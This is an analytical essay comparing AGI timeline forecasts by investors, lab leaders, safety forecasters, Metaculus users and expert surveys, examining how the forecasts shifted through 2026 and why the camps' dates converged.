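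He defined AGI loosely. TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'* quotes him as saying that the models were "as smart as a person". He said that 99% of the time they gave him better answers than almost any expert he could reach. He also said that ChatGPT "blew right through" the Turing test years before and that society had failed to notice. ForkLog points out that he cited no scientific definition or industry consensus, so the claim was his personal assessment.

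The quality of answers is a real measure of ability, and Andreessen can consult better experts than most people. But a job consists of much more than answering questions. For example, he told Rogan that the most advanced programmers in Silicon Valley each ran about 20 bots at once and checked the bots' work every ten minutes. If every bot needs attention each time, that leaves 30 seconds for each. AI that needs checking this often may be extremely useful, but it would be hard to call "highly autonomous", which OpenAI's Charter requires of AGI.

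Andreessen made one checkable forecast in the interview. He said that within a year it would be routine to have 10 to 20 virtual assistants, each with 10 to 20 helpers of its own. That is 110 to 420 bots per person by May 2027. Later, he expected one programmer to oversee up to 1,000 bots and become "1,000 times more productive". That gain would require each extra bot to add as much as a whole programmer. By comparison, Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast.

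The linguist Mark Liberman called the appearance a striking example of "AI promotion (or AI hype, as you please)" in *AI Spontaneities?* (2026). But other investors have made similar claims. Pat Grady of Sequoia Capital, who is not known as an effective accelerationist, told a university's investment committee in September 2026 that AGI had arrived in November 2025. Beliūnas (2026) reports in *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* that Grady chose that month because Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.5 had shown that AI agents could carry out long, complex work on their own. Grady's test is better than Andreessen's because it concerns work, though Grady has a similar financial interest in the answer.

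### Tan, Sacks and the case against regulation

Garry Tan of Y Combinator helped spread Andreessen's April post, according to Analytics Drift, but sharing it was not a forecast. Tan's November 2024 interview with Altman is known for Altman's answer about AGI rather than for any date from Tan.

David Sacks, a technology investor who became the White House's AI adviser, was more sceptical. In August 2025 he called AGI "overhyped", as did the AI researcher Andrew Ng, according to Goldman. The word implies that other people's dates were too early, but not by how much. Someone who expected AGI in 2032 could have used it about forecasts of 2027.

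Denying that AGI is close can help the case against regulation. Many proposed rules, such as limits on training the strongest models, are meant to prevent disasters that only very capable AI could cause. If such AI is decades away, the rules would slow useful products now to provide protection that nobody needs yet, and lawmakers could wait until they understood the danger better. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar accusation against Altman that month. He told Goldman that Altman was helping OpenAI avoid regulation by calling AGI "not a useful term" while the company kept building more powerful models. People who distrust Sacks could make the same charge against him, since he was advising a government that opposed most AI rules.

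A defender of Sacks could reply that Sacks was describing the evidence. OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month, and many people who had expected a breakthrough found only modest improvements. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel said that GPT-5 was nowhere near AGI, because it lacked real understanding and could not keep learning. That summer, even Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts to later dates.

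The reply seems right about August 2025. A motive for saying something doesn't make it false, and people with the opposite motive were changing their minds in the same direction. But one disappointing model was a poor guide to the following year, and by April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland were moving their dates earlier again.

Accelerationists also have arguments against regulation that don't depend on when AGI arrives. Verdon told Fridman that safety was "the perfect cover for centralization of power", because large companies could use fear of AI to win rules that kept out smaller rivals. He would rather make companies liable for the harm their AI does and let customers choose reliable products. In a late 2025 conversation with Sacks, Andreessen addressed the worry that a few companies or super-AIs might control everything. He said that AI was "hyperdemocratizing", with some 600 million users.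 Nonzero replies that wide use is what would give the people who control an AI so much influence.

Claiming that AGI has already arrived can play down the warnings about it, as can claiming that it is far away. If AGI came in February 2026 and most people carried on as before, the warnings look exaggerated. Andreessen dismissed fears of mass unemployment in the same interview in which he dated AGI. In April he had called stories of AI job losses "all fake", according to Common Dreams. But the argument works only if the warnings were about the kind of AGI he means. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo fear systems much more capable than GPT-5.5, so its harmlessness would not reassure them.

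The critic Molly White argues in *Effective obfuscation* that both camps take imminent AGI for granted. Her claim is easier to show for Andreessen in 2026 than for Verdon in 2023.

### Erdil and Besiroglu: in favour of speed, with late dates

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, with Matthew Barnett. That year Erdil and Besiroglu predicted that AGI would arrive around 2045, though they wanted automation to come quickly. They share that wish with effective accelerationists, but it alone does not make them members of the movement.

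In a conversation recorded in about spring 2025, Erdil and Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, compared their forecasts, and Erdil gave his reasons. Erdil thought it would take about 30 years to develop AI that could do any job a person could in principle do remotely. That would be about 2055, ten years later than the date he gave with Besiroglu, so both dates are best read as rough. He expected it to take about 35 years for the US or world economy to grow faster than 5% a year for a couple of consecutive years, while Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15.

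Erdil's main reason was that AI had improved fastest at skills that most jobs don't depend on. In five years, models had gone from hopeless to excellent at competitive programming and had made similar progress in mathematics. But very few people are paid to do mathematics, and scientific progress depends on hundreds of other things that would still limit it. Most jobs require people to carry out long plans, notice when something has gone wrong and adapt, and he saw no comparable trend in those skills. He gave the example of Claude playing the video game Pokémon, where it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave even though it had been trained on many guides to the game and could have given a human player instructions.

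Erdil supported this with an argument from evolution. Computers needed about a 100,000-fold improvement in computing power and software combined to go from decent club player to world champion at chess. Human brains differ far less than that, so evolution can't have selected hard for chess, and it left plenty of room for machines to do better. People differ much less in their ability to run or pick things up than in chess, which suggests that evolution has already refined these skills, so they should be harder for AI to match. Erdil thought the same was true of everyday competence, which nobody finds impressive because nearly everyone has it. He admitted that the pattern has exceptions.

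This is one of the better arguments for a late date, because it explains why impressive test results might not lead to AGI. It also implies that AI will be slow to learn ordinary practical work, and events in 2026 have counted somewhat against that. OpenAI's Astra can operate ordinary computer software, a kind of task on which Barnett had watched an earlier OpenAI agent repeat itself without making progress.

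Erdil had already shortened his forecast once, from the roughly 40 years he gave for the same milestone in November 2023. He changed his mind mostly because of revenue, which he trusted more than test scores. He had expected the leading AI companies to take about ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion, but by 2025 OpenAI's revenue was roughly tripling each year, and its forecast of $100 billion by 2029 looked plausible to him. AI companies' revenue has since grown faster than even *AI 2027* predicted, so by the measure he prefers, he has reason to shorten his forecast again.

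Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way". If every revision makes a forecast earlier, the forecaster can predict the next one and should make it now. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his forecast often enough to show a bias. He added that before he knew much about AI, he might have guessed the economy would take 200 years to reach 30% growth. By November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040. The milestones may not match exactly, but his forecast had again moved earlier, which makes Barnett's question harder to dismiss.

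## Metaculus questions and expert panels

Metaculus has kept two questions about AGI open since 2020, each with written criteria, so its forecasters have less freedom than Altman and Musk to choose a new milestone each time they give a date. The latest community medians, from autumn 2026, were September 2027 for "weakly general AI" and April 2030 for the harder "general AI". Expert panels answering questions with other definitions have given dates closer to 2050.

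### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone can sign up to forecast, as Metaculus explains in *Less Noise, More Truth*. On a question about a date, each forecaster draws a probability curve, which can combine up to five bell-shaped pieces. Metaculus leaves out bots by default and takes a weighted average of the forecasters' latest curves. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 60%, 40% and 20%, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The community's chance is then 30 + 12 + 4 = 46%. The site does the same for every other date, and the community median is the date at which the combined chance reaches 50%.

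Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight in its median. It numbers them from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e to the power of √n. If 1,900 people have forecasts standing, the newest 200 have about nine-tenths of the weight. This keeps the median up to date, but the date can also move because different people happened to visit the site that month.

Metaculus argues that a crowd does well because individual errors tend to cancel out, provided the whole group isn't biased in the same way. That condition is doubtful for AGI questions, because the people who volunteer to forecast AGI are probably more interested in AI than most, and may expect more from it. One of the site's two founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI.

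The site's scoring system does not help much either, because forecasters receive scores when a question resolves, and neither AGI question has resolved in more than six years. A good record on elections or inflation is some evidence of skill, but those forecasters have had far more practice at predicting events a few months away than distant ones.

### "Weakly general AI"

A user listed as Anthony opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* on 18 January 2020, four months before GPT-3 appeared. The original wording, preserved in Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), requires one system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

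- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT exams;
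- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system has to be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to describe what it sees in the game, so developers can't meet these conditions by combining four specialised programs. The milestone is still far below most definitions of AGI, since none of the four tasks is much like a job.

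| When | Community median | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | About 30 years |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | About 20 years |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | Under three years |
| Around the end of 2024 | 11 December 2026 | About two years |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | About two years |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | About two years |
| About June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | About two years |
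| By late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | About a year |

The first three readings come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The Decoder reports that the forecast date moved about 25 years earlier within one year, but its figures show a move of about 17 years, from October 2042 to January 2026. The 25 years is roughly the whole change since 2020, when only about 20 people had made forecasts. By spring 2023, 747 people had. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that period, and The Decoder attributes the change to progress in language models.

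From the end of 2024 until June 2026, the median date moved a year and a half later, so it stayed about two years away while models improved greatly. There are better explanations for this than the apparent one, that forecasters habitually expect AGI after the same interval.

Some of the slippage occurs simply because time passes without such a system appearing. Around the end of 2024, the Metaculus community gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 10 September 2025, 50% by 11 December 2026 and 75% by 5 October 2029. If September 2025 had passed without it and forecasters had learned nothing else, they would have dropped the first 25% and moved the median to the date that split the remaining 75% in half, where the old forecast reached 62.5%. That date is about May 2028 if the probability is spread evenly between the last two dates, or a little earlier if the chance per month was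 falling. The actual median at the end of October 2025 was October 2027, ten months later than before. Waiting alone should have moved it by more than a year, so the news had probably led forecasters to expect weakly general AI sooner than they otherwise would have.

The tests are also old, and AI companies have little reason to run them. A company that sells coding agents gains almost nothing by showing that its model can explore all of a 1980s video game. The limit on SAT exams in the training data may be a bigger problem. Companies train their models on huge amounts of web text, which probably includes more than ten SAT papers, so a strict judge could reject a model for exceeding the limit even if it can prove new theorems.

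The Loebner Prize is no longer running. In March 2025, Metaculus resolved a separate question about the medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "Ambiguous". The AGI question requires only a test of the same type. The site's administrators try to find equivalents for sources that have disappeared, but somebody still has to decide which modern test is equivalent.

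People disagree about which condition is the obstacle. A LessWrong post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an opponent. On Manifold, a play-money betting site, one user bet against weakly general AI by the end of 2025 because of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the need for a unified system (*Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*). The business professor Ethan Mollick counted only the Atari game as unmet, according to Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*. However, he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, and the question requires one system to meet all four conditions. A newer model could presumably match all three results, but someone would have to demonstrate it or credibly claim it.

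The question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting whether developers will make such a statement and how the three would vote in a dispute. A forecaster who comes to expect a strict vote should choose a later date, even if models are improving quickly.

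The question can also resolve to a past date, because the official date is the day developers first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges decide much later. In the reading from late October or before, Metaculus shows a 25% chance that this date will be 23 September 2026 or earlier. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. If judges later decide that Astra qualified, the official arrival date of weakly general AI will be a year before the community's median.

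### "General AI"

The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, also requires a single unified system. According to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, that system has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it, and can send it images and audio as well as text;
- follow written instructions to assemble a detailed model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari, when it has suitable robotic equipment;
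- average at least 90% on MMLU, the test of general knowledge that surprised Lifland in 2022;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The model car makes this milestone harder than many definitions of AGI. An AI that could do every remote job would still fail if it couldn't control a robot well enough to assemble the car. In other ways the milestone is too easy, since it doesn't require the system to carry out a long project or discover anything. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, bettors gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the question will not deserve to be called AGI. This is weak evidence, because few people had bet and the market's creator would make the final judgment, but the worry is reasonable.

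| When | Community median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away | |
| Spring 2022 | Mid-2057 | |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | |
| December 2024 | 2031 | |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | |
| 20 March 2026 | August 2032 | |
| About June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 |
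| By late October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| After 10 November 2026 | 29 April 2030 | |

Small movements in this table mean little. In Longterm Wiki's saved copies, the median moved seven months earlier over seventeen days between February and March 2026, then most of the way back by June. Because the latest forecasts get so much weight, a few dozen people could cause a change of that size.

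The fall since June is harder to dismiss because the median moved almost three years earlier in about five months, after staying between 2031 and 2033 in every reading since spring 2023. Metaculus's 75% point also moved, from June 2041 in the June reading to October 2036 by late October, so the change wasn't limited to people who already expected AGI soon.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's team moved their dates earlier over roughly the same period, but this is not independent confirmation. The Metaculus page lists the team's November update as a factor that might affect the answer, so at least some forecasters have probably read it.

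Another Metaculus question, on how long superintelligence will take to arrive after weakly general AI, shows why "general AI" is a poor substitute for AGI in the ordinary sense. The median answer by late October was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the community's date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before its date for general AI at the time. Medians don't add exactly, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, it would be strange to expect superintelligence first. Either the forecasters think a superintelligent machine might be slow to master the model car task, or the two questions attract people with different views.

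### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences, to avoid relying on volunteers from a forecasting site. It ran the survey in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. The milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

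The combined forecast was a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Fourteen months earlier, the median forecast of 738 researchers had been 2060. Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI further, by about 25 years between spring 2022 and spring 2023, but the researchers, whose date moved by 13 years, had clearly been surprised too.

The date 2047 also depends on how the analysts combined the answers. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and then combine thousands of curves, and that both steps require judgment. For example, if someone gives a 10% chance within ten years, 20% within twenty and 35% within fifty, the date for a 50% chance has to come from the fitted curve.

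AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle ends "sooner than we thought". Even so, some of the forecasts were far too late. The median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem like those that carry a Millennium Prize, as Todd (2026) notes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast.

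Mathematics may be a special case because computers can check proofs, so a 28-year error there does not imply an equal error about AGI. But these researchers were forecasting progress in their own field less than two years before the event, so their expertise in building AI evidently doesn't make them good at predicting when it will reach a milestone.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

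The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

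- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, and expected it in 2047 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)).

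The 2050 median leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that chance moves the median to the date when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That date is about 2057, halfway between the forecast's dates for 50% and 75%. This estimate is rough because the institute took the median of each answer separately, but it is fairer to compare with Metaculus than 2050 is.

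The threshold is very demanding, since AI could beat excellent lawyers, accountants and programmers and still fall short if it were only average in one other profession. A system OpenAI had built but not put on sale wouldn't count either, even if it met every other condition. A footnote on the institute's page describes the milestone differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, but it would allow AI to fail in a few occupations.

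The panel's other answers suggest that the strict threshold explains part of the late date. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% of 25%). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a few very high answers can pull up an average. Still, many of the experts seem to think AI could transform the world without meeting this definition of AGI.

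They may also underestimate how fast AI will progress. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, on METR's measure. The best result when the survey opened was an hour and a half. Experts expected 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, but METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, while the survey was still running. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. If task length doubled every four months, AI would get from an hour and a half to eight hours in about ten months.

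The experts also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in an earlier report on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of the forecasts still fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

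### How much the wording matters

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers' forecasts pointed to 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. One group answered a question about tasks and another answered a question about occupations. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

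The survey told both groups to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, so economic deployment, which Sarma and colleagues include in the later date, is a weak explanation for the gap. A better one may be what people had in mind when they answered. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers had to consider particular jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon or a novelist may give a later date than someone who was thinking about "tasks" in general. If so, much of the 69-year gap reflects how AI Impacts asked the question, and neither year is a reliable guide to when AGI will arrive.

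Grace and colleagues also asked the question in two ways. They asked some people for the year in which the chance of machines reaching the milestone would be 50%, and others for the chance of it happening within a given number of years. People tend to give later dates when asked for probabilities for fixed years, so the researchers combined both forms.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar problem in a 2022 tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Their answers differed sharply depending on whether the question was about AGI, transformative AI or very fast economic growth, according to a report the institute wrote with Hadshar. Using Metaculus's definition of general AI, the superforecasters' median date for a 25% chance of its arrival was 2048. By December 2024, Metaculus forecasters had put their 25% date in 2027. The definition was the same, so the 21-year difference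 must come from who answered and when. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts.

Readers can also misunderstand a question after people have answered it. The institute settles some of its questions by what its panelists later say, so forecasters are predicting the panel's opinion. Someone who expects 20% of the panel to choose an outcome has not given that outcome a 20% chance. The institute revised its 2025 report after presenting some of these answers as ordinary probabilities, and titotal, who had also criticised the *AI 2027* model, published a detailed explanation of the error (Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*). The AGI question has a related weakness, because it depends on when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists. The panel could reach that agreement years after the technology arrives if its members argue about the definition as much as everyone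 else does.

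## Where the camps' dates converged and diverged

Safety forecasters, lab leaders and Metaculus users have all moved their dates, but over very different periods. One way to compare them is a slippage rate, the change in the stated date divided by the time between the two statements. A rate of 0 means the date stayed fixed, a rate of 1 means AGI stayed the same number of years away, and a negative rate means the date moved earlier.

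In February 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028. By January 2026, it was December 2030. AI Futures Project treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so his date moved 2.45 years later in about eleven months, a rate of about 2.7 years per calendar year. The decimal place is unreliable, because the rate would be 3.2 if he meant the very start of 2028 and 2.1 if he meant the very end.

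| Forecaster and milestone | Between | Date moved from | To | Slippage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | February 2025 and January 2026 | Mid-2028 | December 2030 | 2.7 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | January and April 2026 | December 2030 | Mid-2029 | −6 |
| Lifland, AGI | April 2025 and January 2026 | Mid-2031 | January 2035 | 4.7 |
| Legg, human-level AI | 2011 and December 2025 | 2028 | 2028 | 0 |
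| Hassabis, AGI (middle of his range) | January 2025 and October 2026 | January 2029 | April 2029 | 0.1 |
| Musk, AI smarter than any human (latest date he allowed) | April 2024 and January 2026 | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | 1.1 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | End of 2024 and June 2026 | December 2026 | June 2028 | 1 |
| Metaculus, general AI | June and November 2026 | February 2033 | April 2030 | −7 |

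An honest forecaster can have a rate of 1 without changing their mind, though it looks suspicious. Someone who thinks AGI has a 6.7% chance of arriving in any given year, however long the wait has already been, will always have a median date ten years away. If the chance is highest in the next few years and falls after that, the rate from waiting alone is above 1. The invented forecaster in the first section, who learned only that AGI had not arrived over two years, had a rate of about 1.3.

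The rate is also unstable over short periods because it divides by a small number. Kokotajlo's −6 comes from a change of a year and a half in three months. In late November 2026 he gave AI a better than even chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029, so his median had moved at most half a year later since February 2025. His rate over those 21 months is at most 0.3 because his revisions in between mostly cancelled out.

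The rate also doesn't reflect whether a date had already passed when it was changed. Kokotajlo's rate of 2.7 is more than double Musk's 1.1, but Musk's record seems clearly worse because he replaced a deadline that had just passed, while Kokotajlo changed his date more than two years before it was due.

The rate at which a forecaster's date moves can be meaningless if the milestone changes. Kokotajlo's date moved about twenty years earlier during 2020, but he had switched from AGI to a "point of no return". Altman's date moved two years earlier between January 2025 and August 2026, a rate of about −1.3 years per calendar year, but the later forecast required only an internal system that OpenAI would call AGI.

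Musk's latest forecast has the same problem. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, treats this as the April 2024 forecast with the date quietly changed from 2025 to 2027, which would be a rate of 0.8. But the earlier forecast was for AI smarter than any one person, while the new one excludes physical work and requires superhuman skill at everything else. Compared with Musk's January 2026 forecast, which also ended in 2027, the rate is 0. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars on both forecasts, and Musk answered neither offer.

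### The camps at four moments

The table below gives each group's predicted dates at four moments, using the nearest statement where nobody spoke at that moment. For example, Legg's first entry comes from February 2022 and Amodei's last from June 2026. The speakers used their own milestones, so gaps of a year or two between entries mean little.

| | 2020–21 | Early 2023 | Early 2025 | Late 2026 |
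|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety forecasters | Kokotajlo 2029; Cotra 2050; Karnofsky 2060 | Kokotajlo 2027; Cotra 2040; Samotsvety early 2040s | Kokotajlo 2028; Lifland 2031 | Kokotajlo by the end of 2028; *AI 2027* team 35–65% before 2028 |
| Lab leaders | Musk by mid-2025; Legg around 2030; Altman some time after 2031 | Legg 2028; Hassabis 2032 to 2042 | Musk by the end of 2025; Amodei possibly 2026 or 2027; Altman by January 2029; Hassabis 2028 to 2030 | Altman by the end of 2026; Musk by the end of 2027; Amodei mid-2027 to mid-2028; Hassabis late 2028 to late 2029 |
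| Effective accelerationists | Movement did not exist | No date | No date | Andreessen: already here |
| Metaculus, general AI | About 2070 | October 2031 | 2031 | April 2030 |

Safety forecasters' and lab leaders' dates converged. In 2020–21 they ranged from 2025 to 2060, and by early 2025 nearly all of them fell between 2026 and 2031. Cotra, Lifland, Altman and Hassabis accounted for much of the change. Legg and Kokotajlo had named dates around 2030 from the start, so it was mostly the others' dates that moved toward theirs.

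"The late 2020s" still describes the middle of the group better than its full range. When *AI 2027* came out, Alexander told Astral Codex Ten readers to treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, because some of its authors had medians in the early 2030s. His own median in June 2026 was 2034, and Cotra's is probably 2031 or 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has not joined the convergence, and its median is 2050.

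Forecast dates also bunch together as they get nearer to the present, even when the forecasters still disagree. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for the Automated Coder were a little over two years apart in January 2026 and, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, still were in August. But they had moved apart in how long they expected to wait, with Lifland's wait going from about one and a half times Kokotajlo's in January to nearly three times in August.

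Forecasters moved their dates later in 2025, but not all lab leaders held theirs. Kokotajlo, Lifland and both Metaculus medians moved later, while Legg stayed at 2028. Musk's date slipped by as much as two years between April 2024 and January 2026, and Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI slipped by about a year for each year that passed. Hassabis gave several ranges in 2025, one of which reached 2035. Unlike the lab leaders, the forecasters announced their changes and gave reasons for them, which also made the changes much easier for newspapers to report.

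In 2026 a new division appeared between people who say AGI is here and people who still name a later year. It does not follow the camps. Andreessen, Huang and Brockman say AGI is here, Amodei, Hassabis and Kokotajlo name later years, and Altman is somewhere in between. In remarks quoted by Siegler, Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Nearly all the people who name later years have a demanding standard in mind, such as beating top experts at virtually everything, so Brockman could accept all their forecasts without giving up his own claim.

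A predicted date for AGI settles little if the forecaster doesn't define AGI. Lee (2026), in the Korean analysis *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, whose October 2026 edition listed nine predictions for the next twelve months and ended with "AGI 2027". Benaich usually grades himself strictly, requiring every condition of a prediction to come true. He counted only two of the previous year's ten predictions as hits, with five partly right and three wrong. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so Lee asks how anyone will grade it. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, wrote its definition before asking for dates. Its date of 2050 is 23 years later than Benaich's, but nobody can tell how much of that gap reflects disagreement about AI rather than different definitions of AGI.

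### Why the dates came together

The simplest explanation for the convergence is that everyone saw the same evidence. If so, their dates should move at about the same time, both earlier and later, and since 2022 they mostly have. Kokotajlo and Metaculus forecasters moved their dates earlier around the release of ChatGPT. In 2025, when some results disappointed, both moved their dates later. In 2026 they moved them earlier again, as did Hassabis. If forecasters had only been persuading one another to choose ever earlier dates, they probably would not have chosen later ones in 2025.

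People who rely on the same evidence can also make the same mistake. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Forecasters often estimate a new model's horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam finds that, at 80% reliability, these estimates are 33 times longer than the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than at Google. The horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 times longer than OpenAI's and 114 times longer than Google's.

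Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, or twenty months at four months per doubling, so a forecaster who mistook one horizon for the other would be less than two years too early. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, a correction of twenty months won't be enough. But four months is a short period for judging a trend, and METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which was based on the pace of research instead of the length of tasks, pointed the other way.

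Forecasters also influence each other. Lifland lists "further digesting" Cotra's 2022 revision as a possible reason for one of his changes, and in its April 2026 update the AI Futures Project gave some weight to the views of researchers at AI companies. Listening to well-informed colleagues is sensible, but it makes agreement among forecasters weaker evidence. If the errors of ten equally good forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, their average forecast is only about as reliable as the average of two independent ones.

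Kokotajlo's respect for his colleagues made his August 2026 estimates more cautious, so deference does not always lead to earlier dates. Mutual influence better explains why dates within the circle are close together than why they are early.

Another explanation is money. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes the German AI researcher Kristian Kersting, who says that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thinks even their warnings serve this purpose, because calling AI too dangerous for anyone else to operate makes customers dependent on the company. This is a good reason to discount what lab leaders say. But it can't explain why Cotra, who had no AI product to sell, moved her date by ten years in 2022, or why Kokotajlo kept roughly the same date after leaving OpenAI. Safety organisations also need donors, and an early date makes their work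 look more urgent, but a group chasing donations would be unlikely to have publicised its move to later dates in 2025.

Beliefs also affect where people work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. People who expect AGI soon also have more reason to work on its dangers. Both camps would then predict earlier dates than other researchers, even if everyone was honest. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which Barfield cites, more than three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

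Selection can explain why the camps' dates are earlier than those of outsiders, but it is a weaker explanation for why the same people changed their minds. Lifland was already forecasting AI in 2021, and his median still fell by 29 years in about four years. Shared evidence seems to account for most of the change in dates, and selection for much of the remaining gap between the camps and academic researchers. Mutual influence probably made the agreement look stronger than it is. Commercial motives are easiest to see in the choice of milestone, as when a company chooses its own definition of AGI.

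### Do both camps share one ideology?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, think the camps share much more than their dates. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they trace the values behind much of the race to build AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps those people avoid accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

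*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises a more practical part of the argument, that AGI has no defined purpose. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical scanner because they know what it is for, but nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything in the same way. This objection would hold even if the history of the seven movements were wrong.

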